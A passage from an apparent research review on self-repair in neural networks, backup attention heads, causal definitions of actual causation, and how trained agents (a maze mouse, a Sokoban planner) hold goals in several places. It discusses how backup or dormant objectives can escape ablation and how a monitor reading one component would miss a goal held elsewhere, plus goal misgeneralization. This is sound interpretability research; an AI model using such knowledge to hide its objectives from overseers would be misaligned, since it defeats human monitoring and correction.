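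Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Of these, head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. The other opposing head, 11.10, had a curved response because it was reacting to the core largely through 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the core, its response became linear. The last two heads, backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, did not measurably respond.

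*Conditional Co-Ablation* presents the backups differently, as dormant components that the network recruits once the name movers are gone. It includes a construction that shows how complete dormancy could be:

scores = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here w is the pattern of token scores that forms the answer, and b is the backup's activation, which equals 1. The variable q is 1 while the main route works and 0 once it is gone. While q = 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so ablating or nudging it changes nothing, and in the intact network the backup looks exactly like a component with no function. When q = 0, the backup supplies the whole answer. This is the same as the replacement solution in the toy network.

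The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0 with the dose, the backup in this construction contributes 1 − λ. This is the law of Ahmad and colleagues with an own term of 1 and a slope of −1, and here the component contributes nothing in the intact network. A negative slope therefore shows that a component contributes more as the core weakens, but not that it opposed the answer beforehand.

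The intact contribution, own + γ, is needed to tell what a head was doing before the removal, and it differs between heads. Head 10.7 was opposing the answer. The eight backup name movers, taken together, were already supporting it, so they were neither dormant nor, as a group, opposing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives further evidence that they are active in the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers identifies the documented backups almost as well as ranking them by their response to the removal.

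The accounts conflict over whether a backup responds in proportion to the loss from the start or only once the loss is large enough, and the results so far don't settle it. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no slope for two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, while in *Conditional Co-Ablation* the eight backups together roughly tripled their contribution. But the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signals of two name movers and left the third, 10.0, free to respond, while the other experiment set all three to zero. Perhaps some backups respond only when the third is gone too, which would look like recruitment, or perhaps the two methods measure different things.

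An experiment that weakened all three name movers together, in small steps between λ = +1 and λ = −1, could show whether the compensation comes from a standing coupling or a recruited backup. With a standing coupling, compensation would begin at the first step, whereas a recruited backup's contribution would stay flat and then rise. The experimenters would need to examine prompts one at a time, because averages over hundreds of pairs, like those behind the existing lines, would form a smooth slope even if the backup switched on at a different λ for each prompt.

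The answer matters for finding objectives because mild interference with a working network could reveal a backup that responds in proportion to the disruption, but would miss one that responds only above a threshold. Even a proportional response would not show what the backup contains. The backup might only counteract the core's output, in which case it adds nothing once the core is silent, or it might make a positive contribution of its own and so be able to produce the behaviour without the core.

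### Layers that correct their neighbours

If opposition is a standing feature of language models, it should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for it by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If two vectors of equal length have a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first.

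Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the outputs of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The average similarity between these outputs was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. MLP layers seemed to do most of the correcting, offsetting the outputs of both the attention layer before them and the previous MLP layer.

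Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up and down as the next layer received it, to rule out the possibility that the two layers point in opposite directions because both react to something earlier. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they reduced it, the opposition weakened along a nearly straight line. When they removed it completely, the next layer in many cases began to write in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the network's early layers. A single gradual response thus ranged from erasing the contribution to something like replacing it. They caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism might explain the result of full removal.

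The correction is selective. The next layer reversed some directions of the earlier layer's output almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might output "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this hypothesis. If they are right, a goal-like direction found in one layer's output could be a candidate that the next layer removes, and the probe that found it would not detect the removal.

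GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the two families that didn't show correction between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small still has backup heads, so this correction can't be the general source of self-repair.

### Why training might produce compensation

Nobody disables a language model's attention heads in ordinary use, so McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against such damage looks like a waste of parameters. There are several possible explanations, and they have different implications for whether a goal would have a backup.

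Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause. This training method sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary, but it might affect the kind of compensation that develops. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3 both have dropout after their attention and MLP layers, and suggest this is one reason neighbouring layers in those models do not correct each other. That would make sense, because a correction does harm if dropout has deleted what it was meant to correct, whereas a second copy is useful. On this view, agents trained with dropout should have more duplicate goal representations than agents trained without it. Researchers could test this by training the same agent both ways.

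McGrath and colleagues conjecture that some of the many small weight updates in training may temporarily break a component. A network that still worked despite the breakage would then do better, so the breakage would act like naturally occurring dropout. If so, backups should be most common for components whose removal would reduce reward the most. A goal representation that guides every action would be an obvious candidate.

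Such a backup need not steer towards the same goal as the component it replaces, because the pressure described here favours any component that keeps performance up during training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a component that steered towards the end of the level would have worked as a backup for one that steered towards the coin. It would have stopped working as a backup once the coin was moved. No experiment has yet shown natural dropout at work, let alone shown it producing a backup with a different goal.

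Compensation could also be a by-product. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but changed their minds about part of the effect when they found the role of LayerNorm. Copy suppression and the correction of neighbouring layers also operate in undamaged networks, where they presumably have some other use, such as restraining overconfident predictions. If compensation comes entirely from rescaling or relaxed erasure, it gives no reason to expect a second goal. An agent might appear to withstand the removal of its goal representation only because that representation had less net influence than its direct effect suggested.

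Iterative inference gives more reason to expect real duplicates. On this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the stream, and heads in several layers can do the same job. The first head to do the job also writes a signal to the stream that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. When they gave the backup name movers the version of the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. They also found heads that do less when their own output is already in the stream they read. In GPT-2 Medium, they added three times head L21H1's output to its input, and its direct effect fell.

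They also report a good deal of contrary evidence. Some common kinds of head do not seem to have backups, and some tasks need a chain of specialised heads that later layers could not easily repeat. If the hypothesis holds for goals, compensation depends on whether later layers can work the goal out again. They can still read an instruction in the prompt, which fits the redundant routes that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in their coding model. A goal that a single early component supplies from its weights would be harder to reconstruct.

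Something similar may apply to damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers, with 4 or 10 layers and no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although the training sequences contained no errors, the models often continued a sequence correctly after the experimenters blanked out or altered some of its numbers. Disabling some or all of the eight heads in a single layer also left accuracy nearly unchanged on average. The models got half the answers right with 40% of the numbers damaged, and after further training on moderately damaged sequences, they did so with 90% damaged.

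Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad inputs and repair after internal damage as related but distinct, but their result shows that robustness can arise in a network that was never trained to cope with damage. A regular sequence repeats the same information, so a network that uses all of it will tolerate losing some. Similarly, an agent may represent its target in several places if it can infer the target from several parts of what it sees, but in only one place if the target depends on one small cue.

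Later training can change the balance again. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on the task with Mary and John. After three passes through the data, the average margin was 11.56, about three times that of the original model. The existing heads grew stronger, and new components appeared that worked in the same way. One backup, head 10.10, became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The heads that oppose the answer also grew stronger and remained so through longer training, although they lower the margin on this task.

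Instruction tuning may strengthen the main route more than its backups. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating directions in the base versions of their four models, which had not been instruction-tuned, so the compensation dates from pretraining. In three of the four, the compensating directions restored a smaller share of the lost verdict after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22–27% to about 10%. The share probably fell because the verdict itself had become much stronger.

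Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers. When they trained it on sentences that ended in a random name, the name movers lost their ability to copy the correct one. A few passes through the original data restored the old mechanism in the same heads. If goals behave similarly, training an agent on a new objective could disable the components that carried the old one but leave them easy to restore. Ablation would not expose such a dormant objective, because it returns through further training, not through the loss of another component.

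## If a backup stands ready, which component is in control?

When one component drives a behaviour and another would take over in its absence, it is unclear which one to call the network's objective. At the end of their study of the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues asked whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that the theory of actual causation might help. That theory concerns the causes of particular events, such as the breaking of one bottle, rather than general tendencies, such as the tendency of rocks to break glass.

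### The counterfactual test

Ablation rests on the idea that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, took this idea from David Hume, and lawyers know it as the but-for test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and gives ablation as the way to test this.

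Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation but not necessary for it. An effect does not depend on its real cause when there is also what he called a preempted potential cause, which did not produce the effect but would have if the real cause had been absent. Lewis therefore defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before.

Suppose a main component writes to the residual stream, a later backup reads this and stays inactive, and the main component's contribution then reaches the final sum. The output depends on the contribution reaching the sum, because by then the backup can no longer respond. The contribution depends in turn on the main component. The main component is therefore a cause of the output, even though the backup would have preserved the output if the main component had been removed.

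Following a chain of dependence can also identify false causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats a standard counterexample in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Mueller expects such chains to be the norm in neural networks, where very many routes connect any two components.

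### Two rocks and one bottle

The best-known test case involves two expert rock-throwers, Suzy and Billy, who both aim at the same bottle. In the version called overdetermination, their rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have been enough to shatter it. In the version called preemption, which Hall describes in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle and Billy's flies through the place where it stood.

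Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, the rocks hit simultaneously and the two throws have the same causal role. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and only her throw breaks the bottle. If either one had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken in both cases, so by the but-for test neither throw is a cause. Two attention heads that both write the answer resemble the simultaneous rocks, and a backup that stays inactive while the main head works resembles Billy's late rock.

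Suzy's early throw did make some difference, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later and into different pieces. Hall removes that difference with an example he owes to Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors and its own propulsion, programmed to make the bottle shatter at exactly the time and in exactly the way it does. If Suzy's rock had strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have made up for it, but her rock is on course, so the Smart Rock does nothing. Suzy's throw still breaks the bottle, although it makes no difference even to the details. A backup that restores a component's entire contribution plays the same role as the Smart Rock.

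Lewis's later paper *Causation As Influence* separates cases by when the alternative fails. In late cutting, which he had earlier called late preemption, the effect itself stops the alternative, as when Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has already broken. In early cutting, something stops the alternative before the effect occurs. Information in a transformer flows only forwards during a single pass, so the output cannot stop a backup that feeds into it, and any preemption within the pass must be early cutting. An agent that acts over many steps could also show late cutting. For example, one component might steer it to the exit, ending the episode before a second component would have steered it there.

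### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that treats the two stories differently, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition applies to a set of variables and the equations that fix their values. A neural network suits it well because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, experimenters know every equation and can read or set every variable. In Halpern's version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

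1. X really has the value x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. For some set W of other variables and some other value x′, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller set of variables within it meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The earlier versions allowed W to take values it did not actually have, whereas the 2015 version only allows W to be held at its actual values. X can also be a group of variables, and each member is then part of a cause.

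To apply this to preemption, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Suzy's rock actually hits, so Billy's doesn't. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, and this remains true whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

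The same reasoning works for a main head A with a silent backup B:

A = 1

B = 1 − A

output = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and 0 otherwise

In the intact network, the main component A is 1, the backup B is 0 and the output is 1. Setting A to 0 switches B on, which keeps the output at 1. But if B is held at 0, setting A to 0 brings the output to 0. A's activity is therefore an actual cause of the output, and B's is not, because B is inactive. For this run of the network, the main component is the answer to the question that McGrath and colleagues raised.

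An experimenter can run this test by ablating A while holding the backup at its output from the intact run. Measuring the direct effect is a stricter test because it holds every other component fixed. That is too strict for a component that works through others, such as the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small. Under Halpern's definition, the experimenter can freeze only the backup and let the name movers respond. This is probably also the better test for a goal representation, if the representation works by influencing the components that select an action.

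With real heads, the answer depends on what counts as the outcome. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers reduced the average margin from 2.57 to 2.29, and also holding the eight documented backups at their intact outputs reduced it to 1.72. If the outcome is a margin above 2, the name movers together count as its cause. If the outcome is that the correct name scores higher, freezing those eight heads is not enough. Even with everything else frozen, removing the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 leaves an average margin of 0.05, so whether they count as the cause would probably vary from prompt to prompt.

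### Where the definition gives odd answers

Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. Removing only one of them doesn't prevent the fire, whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values. Removing both does, so the pair is the cause and each event is only part of it. Similarly, if two heads were both active and each was sufficient alone, each would be only part of the cause. Under the older versions of the definition, each would be a cause by itself.

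The versions also disagree about unequal contributions. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. The older versions count Jane as a cause of his death. Under the 2015 version she is not even part of a cause, because changing Julie's dose to zero would save him. But if the smallest dose Julie could have given was a half, Bob survives only if both doses change, and Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn finds it unreasonable that Jane's status should depend on options Julie did not take. He proposes that a theory should treat a possible cause as preempted only when there is independent evidence of preemption.

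The backup name movers are in a position like Jane's. They are already active in the intact network, so they are minor contributors as well as stand-ins. Whether they are part of the cause may depend on which values an experimenter allows the name movers to take, and zero, mean and resample ablation each set different values. Dyrkolbotn's principle would support counting them as contributors, since their activity in the intact network has been documented.

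Erasure is a more serious problem. Suppose component x adds 2 to an agent's score for going left, an eraser always subtracts whatever x adds, and the rest of the network adds 1. The agent goes left with a margin of 1, and would do so without x. But if we hold the eraser at −2 and remove x, the margin falls to −1 and the agent goes right. By the definition, x is an actual cause of the agent's going left, even though its net influence is zero.

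Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, which seems wrong. Halpern proposes disregarding imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. This would rule out imagining an eraser that subtracts 2 when there is nothing to erase. But a backup that stays inactive when the main component is inactive is just as abnormal, and the argument that the main component is the cause depends on imagining that situation. This difficulty arises in practice, because Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the compensating parts they studied opposed the core in the intact network.

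Philosophers have continued to refine the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later proposals, including one that defines a cause as a necessary member of a sufficient set, but uses Halpern's 2015 version. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also uses Halpern's 2015 version, but there the causes are features of a network's input, not components inside it.

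### What single ablations miss

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual test without allowing for its known failures. If two neurons excite a third that is already near its maximum, removing either one hardly changes anything, so a search that removes one component at a time will discard both. The search could be missing many causes, and researchers would not know how many or what kind.

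He rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable, because the omissions may not be random. If some kinds of information are more redundant than others, the method would systematically miss them. This would be a serious problem for locating objectives if, as the natural-dropout conjecture implies, training tends to back up the components that matter most for reward.

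Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so they each make a measurable difference and a search can find them.

Several later studies found redundancy, but not all of it is overdetermination. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the experimenters ablated a group of 21 heads that promote the learned answer. For 85.5% of the answers that changed, ablating any one head alone would not have changed the answer. Single ablations still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads were adding partial contributions, as Mueller would expect. An experimenter who recorded only the final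 answers might have suspected overdetermination. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Other results show that a group of attention heads can matter far more than its most prominent members. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the five strongest removed only 4.7% of this ability in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. Ablating the whole community of connected heads in GPT-2 Large destroyed the ability, but that community contains 184 of the model's 720 heads, and ablating it also badly damaged the model's handling of ordinary text. Ablating control groups of other heads removed 20% to 24% of the ability. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) measures the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroys the ability to copy text. That group grew from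 one or two heads in small models early in training to three in large models late in training. Neither result shows whether the spare heads were already contributing to the ability before the ablation or began to do so only afterward.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a demonstration in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Using the task with Mary and John, they ablated single connections in GPT-2 small, changing what one component receives from another. To find OR gates among the signals entering each component, they selected connections that could restore the behaviour in a corrupted run but whose removal did not harm a normal run. Removing one connection from such a gate had little effect on the output. The signals entering a gate came almost entirely from components with the same function.

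Cutting one connection does not disturb the sender of the other signal, so that sender cannot have switched on in response. Its signal must already have been present and sufficient, which distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. However, Chen and colleagues measured the effect at the model's final output, so the receiving component may have weakened and later components may have made up the difference. They also note that an effect small enough to ignore is not necessarily zero. Still, Mueller's concession looks out of date for connections in a small model, though the evidence for whole components in large models is weaker.

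### Does ablation at least find the main component?

Mueller says that in preemption a simple ablation would reveal the main component but not its backup. This holds only if the backup compensates partially. If the main component contributes a and the rest of the network restores a fraction r of it, the experimenter sees a loss of

(1 − r) × a

In the studies described earlier, r was roughly 0.7 for middle layers of the Chinchilla model and nearly 0.9 for the name movers in GPT-2 small. When r reaches 1, ablating the main component has no visible effect, so it looks as irrelevant as its backup. In the smallest Pythia model, r was slightly above 1, so ablation made the heads that supply the answer look slightly harmful.

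*Conditional Co-Ablation* warns that measurements on the intact model can underestimate the importance of both the main component and its backup. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

Treating every tiny change as a sign of causation doesn't solve the problem, because it counts too many things as causes. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* describes this objection in the case of the rocks. A dog barking in the distance makes the window vibrate imperceptibly and so slightly changes how it breaks, which by this standard makes the bark a cause of the breaking. Similarly, removing almost anything from a transformer shifts the final rescaling and with it every logit. Researchers therefore need a threshold for how large a change must be to count, and the effect of removing a main component with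 a good enough backup will fall below it.

### An agent with two controllers

A toy agent shows what this means for goals. It goes left if its margin for "left" over "right" is positive, right if the margin is negative, and stands still at zero. Controller A adds 2 to "left". Controller B contributes only when A is silent. Its contribution is also 2, and may favour left or right.

| Margin for "left" | B also favours left | B favours right |
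|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | +2 | +2 |
| Without B | +2 | +2 |
| Without A | +2 | −2 |
| Without A, with B held silent | 0 | 0 |
| With A retargeted to "right" | −2 | −2 |

If B also favours left, removing A changes nothing, so an experimenter would think A irrelevant and discard the component that is steering the agent. If B favours right, removing A moves the margin from +2 to −2, a change of 4, which is twice what A contributes. This exaggerates A's importance, and the experimenter may conclude that the agent's whole objective was in A. The change of sign is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because an agent that had lost its only goal would stand still instead of heading right as firmly as it had headed left.

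The usual analysis could also mislabel what happened. Removing A has a direct effect of −2 in both versions, so self-repair (total minus direct effect) is +2 if B favours left and −2 if B favours right. Rushing and Nanda's scheme would class the −2 as downstream breakage, but in the toy agent B is working properly and favours right.

Retargeting succeeds in both versions. When an experimenter changes A's output from 2 for "left" to 2 for "right", A stays active, B stays inactive, and the agent goes right. This would be strong evidence that A controls the agent, but it provides no information about B. Suppose A responds to a red sign that is present in every test room. In a room without the sign, A is inactive and B controls the agent. If B favours left, the agent returns to the old target despite the edit. If B favours right, the agent would have gone right in that room even without the edit.

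A different trigger for B changes the result. Suppose B favours left and contributes 2 − a, where a is A's contribution, so that it makes up any shortfall. B is still silent in the intact agent, where a is 2. But when the experimenter sets a to −2, B contributes 4, the margin stays at +2, and retargeting fails. Successful retargeting is therefore evidence against a backup that responds to any deviation in A, but not against one that responds only when A is silent. Real networks may fall in between. When Ahmad and colleagues gave the core neuron in Llama-3-8B the signal for the opposite verdict, the combined margin for the correct verdicts fell from 7.78 to 3.67 but did not reverse. Counterweights explain part of this resistance, and information that reaches the verdict by other routes presumably explains much of the rest.

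Behaviour can also depend on a component that has no goal. In Hall's wartime sequel, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would have intercepted her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing he does helps to produce it. Hall concludes that "cause" covers both dependence, where the effect would not have happened otherwise, and production, where one event helps to bring about another. In the toy agent, suppose that a third component keeps B silent without favouring either direction, and that B would otherwise add 3 to "right" even while A is active. Removing the third component moves the margin from +2 to −1 and reverses the agent's direction. An experimenter could easily mistake the third component for the agent's goal.

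### Three senses of control

"In control" can mean that a component is producing the behaviour now. In the intact toy agent, this is A, whatever B contains. The Halpern–Pearl test identifies A if the experimenter knows that B exists and keeps it inactive. Measuring the direct effect identifies A even if the experimenter doesn't know about B. Erasure can make both methods give the wrong result.

Being "in control" can also mean that a component would govern the behaviour after some specified change. If the change is deleting A, the component in control is B. If the change is retargeting A, the answer depends on what triggers B. Lewis's remarks on control fit this sense. He wrote that for a person to control an outcome, the outcome must depend on what the person does, and what the person does must depend on which outcome they want, over a fairly wide range of alternatives. By this standard,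 one successful edit is weak evidence of control. An experimenter would need to give the goal representation many different targets and find that the behaviour follows each one.

In the third sense, a component is in control if it governs the behaviour in untested situations. Here the environment switches control from A to B, as when the red sign is missing. Ablating A may imitate this, but only if the situation silences A in the same way and leaves B's inputs as they were in the experiment. Knowing which component acts now is of little help in predicting what happens in such situations, which are usually the ones that matter for safety.

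A backup with the same goal as the component it replaces does not make the agent's behavior harder to predict. If A and B both steer left wherever the agent might be, an observer can predict that it will go left without knowing which of them is active, or even that there are two.

However, the condition "wherever the agent might find itself" is hard to meet. If A steered towards the coin in CoinRun and B towards the end of the level, B would look like a copy of A on every training level. Ablations on familiar inputs can therefore show that two components' goals coincide on those inputs, but not that the goals are the same. Whether trained agents contain such pairs is an empirical question.

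Even if the backup is a true copy of A, deleting A does not remove the goal. Retargeting is also harder, because editing A produces an agent that pursues the new goal while A is active and the old one whenever A is inactive. The edit can therefore introduce a conflict that the original agent did not have. A monitor that reads only A would show no goal while A is inactive. A copy is also harder to discover than a backup with a different goal, because removing A leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the backup had a different goal, removing A would change the behaviour in situations where the two goals diverge.

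## Do trained agents hold their goals in more than one place?

Controllers A and B in the toy agent are invented, and few researchers have searched a trained agent for anything like them. The fullest search is the maze study by Mini and colleagues, who found one goal held in many places in the network and signs of a second goal that competes with it.

### The cheese and the corner

The agent is a mouse in a maze. Its network, which comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step, the network receives a small picture of the maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it in place. During training, the mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. As with the coin in CoinRun, the reward therefore hardly distinguished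 between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner.

When the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. In a few mazes it reached neither. To see whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues looked at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

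They then fitted a statistical model to three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese, both along the path and in a straight line. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances eliminated more than a third of the errors. The further away the cheese was, the less likely the mouse was to go for it.

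Straight-line distance improved the prediction even after the model controlled for path length. That would be strange in an agent that planned the shortest route, because its choices would depend only on the number of steps. The mouse seems drawn to cheese that is close in the picture, even when walls make the route long.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The most informative distance was the one between the cheese and the corner, which should not matter to an agent that wanted only cheese. But such an agent would behave in much the same way if it recognised cheese less reliably in unfamiliar places, so the statistics alone do not establish a second goal.

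### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers compared these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose activity follows the cheese. This supports the claim that all 11 encode its location.

To test the channels' influence, they replaced the activity of all 11 with activity from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the mouse's preferred action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry something else that has a small effect.

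The 40% is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese would change the action at the same squares. Even a complete transfer of the goal would not change every action, because the old and new locations can lie in the same direction. If moving the real cheese also changed 40% of actions, the 11 channels could account for the whole effect, but if it changed 80%, they would account for about half.

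A further check covered every open square in 30 mazes and included a control group of channels. The table shows the average change in the mouse's action probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, but most of the disturbance those channels caused was unrelated to location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of location is weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese. They also note that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

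### Retargeting the mouse

The researchers next tried to choose the mouse's destination by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to a high value at that location. In some mazes the mouse went there and ignored the real cheese, but in others the edit didn't draw it there, much as real cheese sometimes doesn't.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the typical probability of taking the right step along the shortest path:

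score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i, and t is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This gap compounds with each step. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. Editing several channels also worked better than making a stronger edit to one, so the goal signal is spread over them.

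Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. This is plausible, but the edits were also crude. Real cheese produces a natural pattern of activity across each channel, whereas the experimenters raised one number per channel on a grid coarser than the maze. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the edits imitated cheese poorly in the known channels.

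### Hiding the cheese, strengthening the corner

Another intervention used all 128 channels. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference in activity the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

At the starting square, this result follows from arithmetic:

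activity with cheese − (activity with cheese − activity without cheese) = activity without cheese

Later layers get their information about the maze through this layer, so the mouse has to act there as though the cheese were absent. The same vector usually kept working as the mouse moved, which is more informative. It also worked in a different maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector led to different behaviour from removing the cheese.

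When its pull towards the cheese was weakened, the mouse typically headed towards the top right. The researchers also built a top-right vector by comparing each maze with a version in which a path reached further into that corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. With the cheese vector, subtracting reduced cheese-seeking but adding did not increase it.

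The failed subtraction shows that removing a direction that can strengthen a goal does not necessarily delete the goal. Other activity may also draw the mouse towards the corner, or the vector may capture something that can attract the mouse but does not normally do so. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, both effects appeared, which suggests that the two goals depend on at least partly separate activity.

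### Many carriers without demonstrated self-repair

Mini and colleagues call the goal representations redundant, but they did not demonstrate self-repair. The 11 channels are in the same layer and are calculated in parallel, so silencing one cannot make another respond within the same pass. They seem to contribute together rather than act as a main component and its backups. Later layers could still compensate for a silenced channel by relying more on the other ten. Testing this would require silencing the channels separately and together and comparing the damage. The resampling test replaced all 11 at once, and the retargeting test added a signal instead of removing one, so neither made this comparison.

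The corner goal competes with the cheese in the intact network, so it is not a silent backup either. The mouse failed to reach the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes studied. But someone trying to delete the cheese goal would get much the same result as if the network had a backup with a different goal.

Channel 55 is therefore not the only channel that carries the cheese goal. The 11 channels together probably don't carry all of it either, since real cheese has a stronger effect on the mouse than they do. Cheese is also not the mouse's only goal, because the corner attracts it too.

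### A plan in every layer

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that has to plan further ahead than the maze agent, which only has to move towards a place. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The network is small, with 1.28 million parameters according to the researchers' talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. It is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one move to the next. Its three layers have 32 channels each and all run three times before every move, and the top layer feeds back into the bottom one.

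Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Together, these path channels trace routes from boxes to targets and predict movements up to 50 steps ahead. The network extends a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two pieces meet.

The plan appears in all three layers, but the duplication is uneven. Six channels represent pushes to the right, two in each layer, while the six channels for pushes down are all in the lower two layers. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why so many channels are useful. Information spreads only one square per convolution, so a plan that passes through several layers grows faster. The channels also cover different times, with some storing moves for roughly the next ten steps and others storing later moves.

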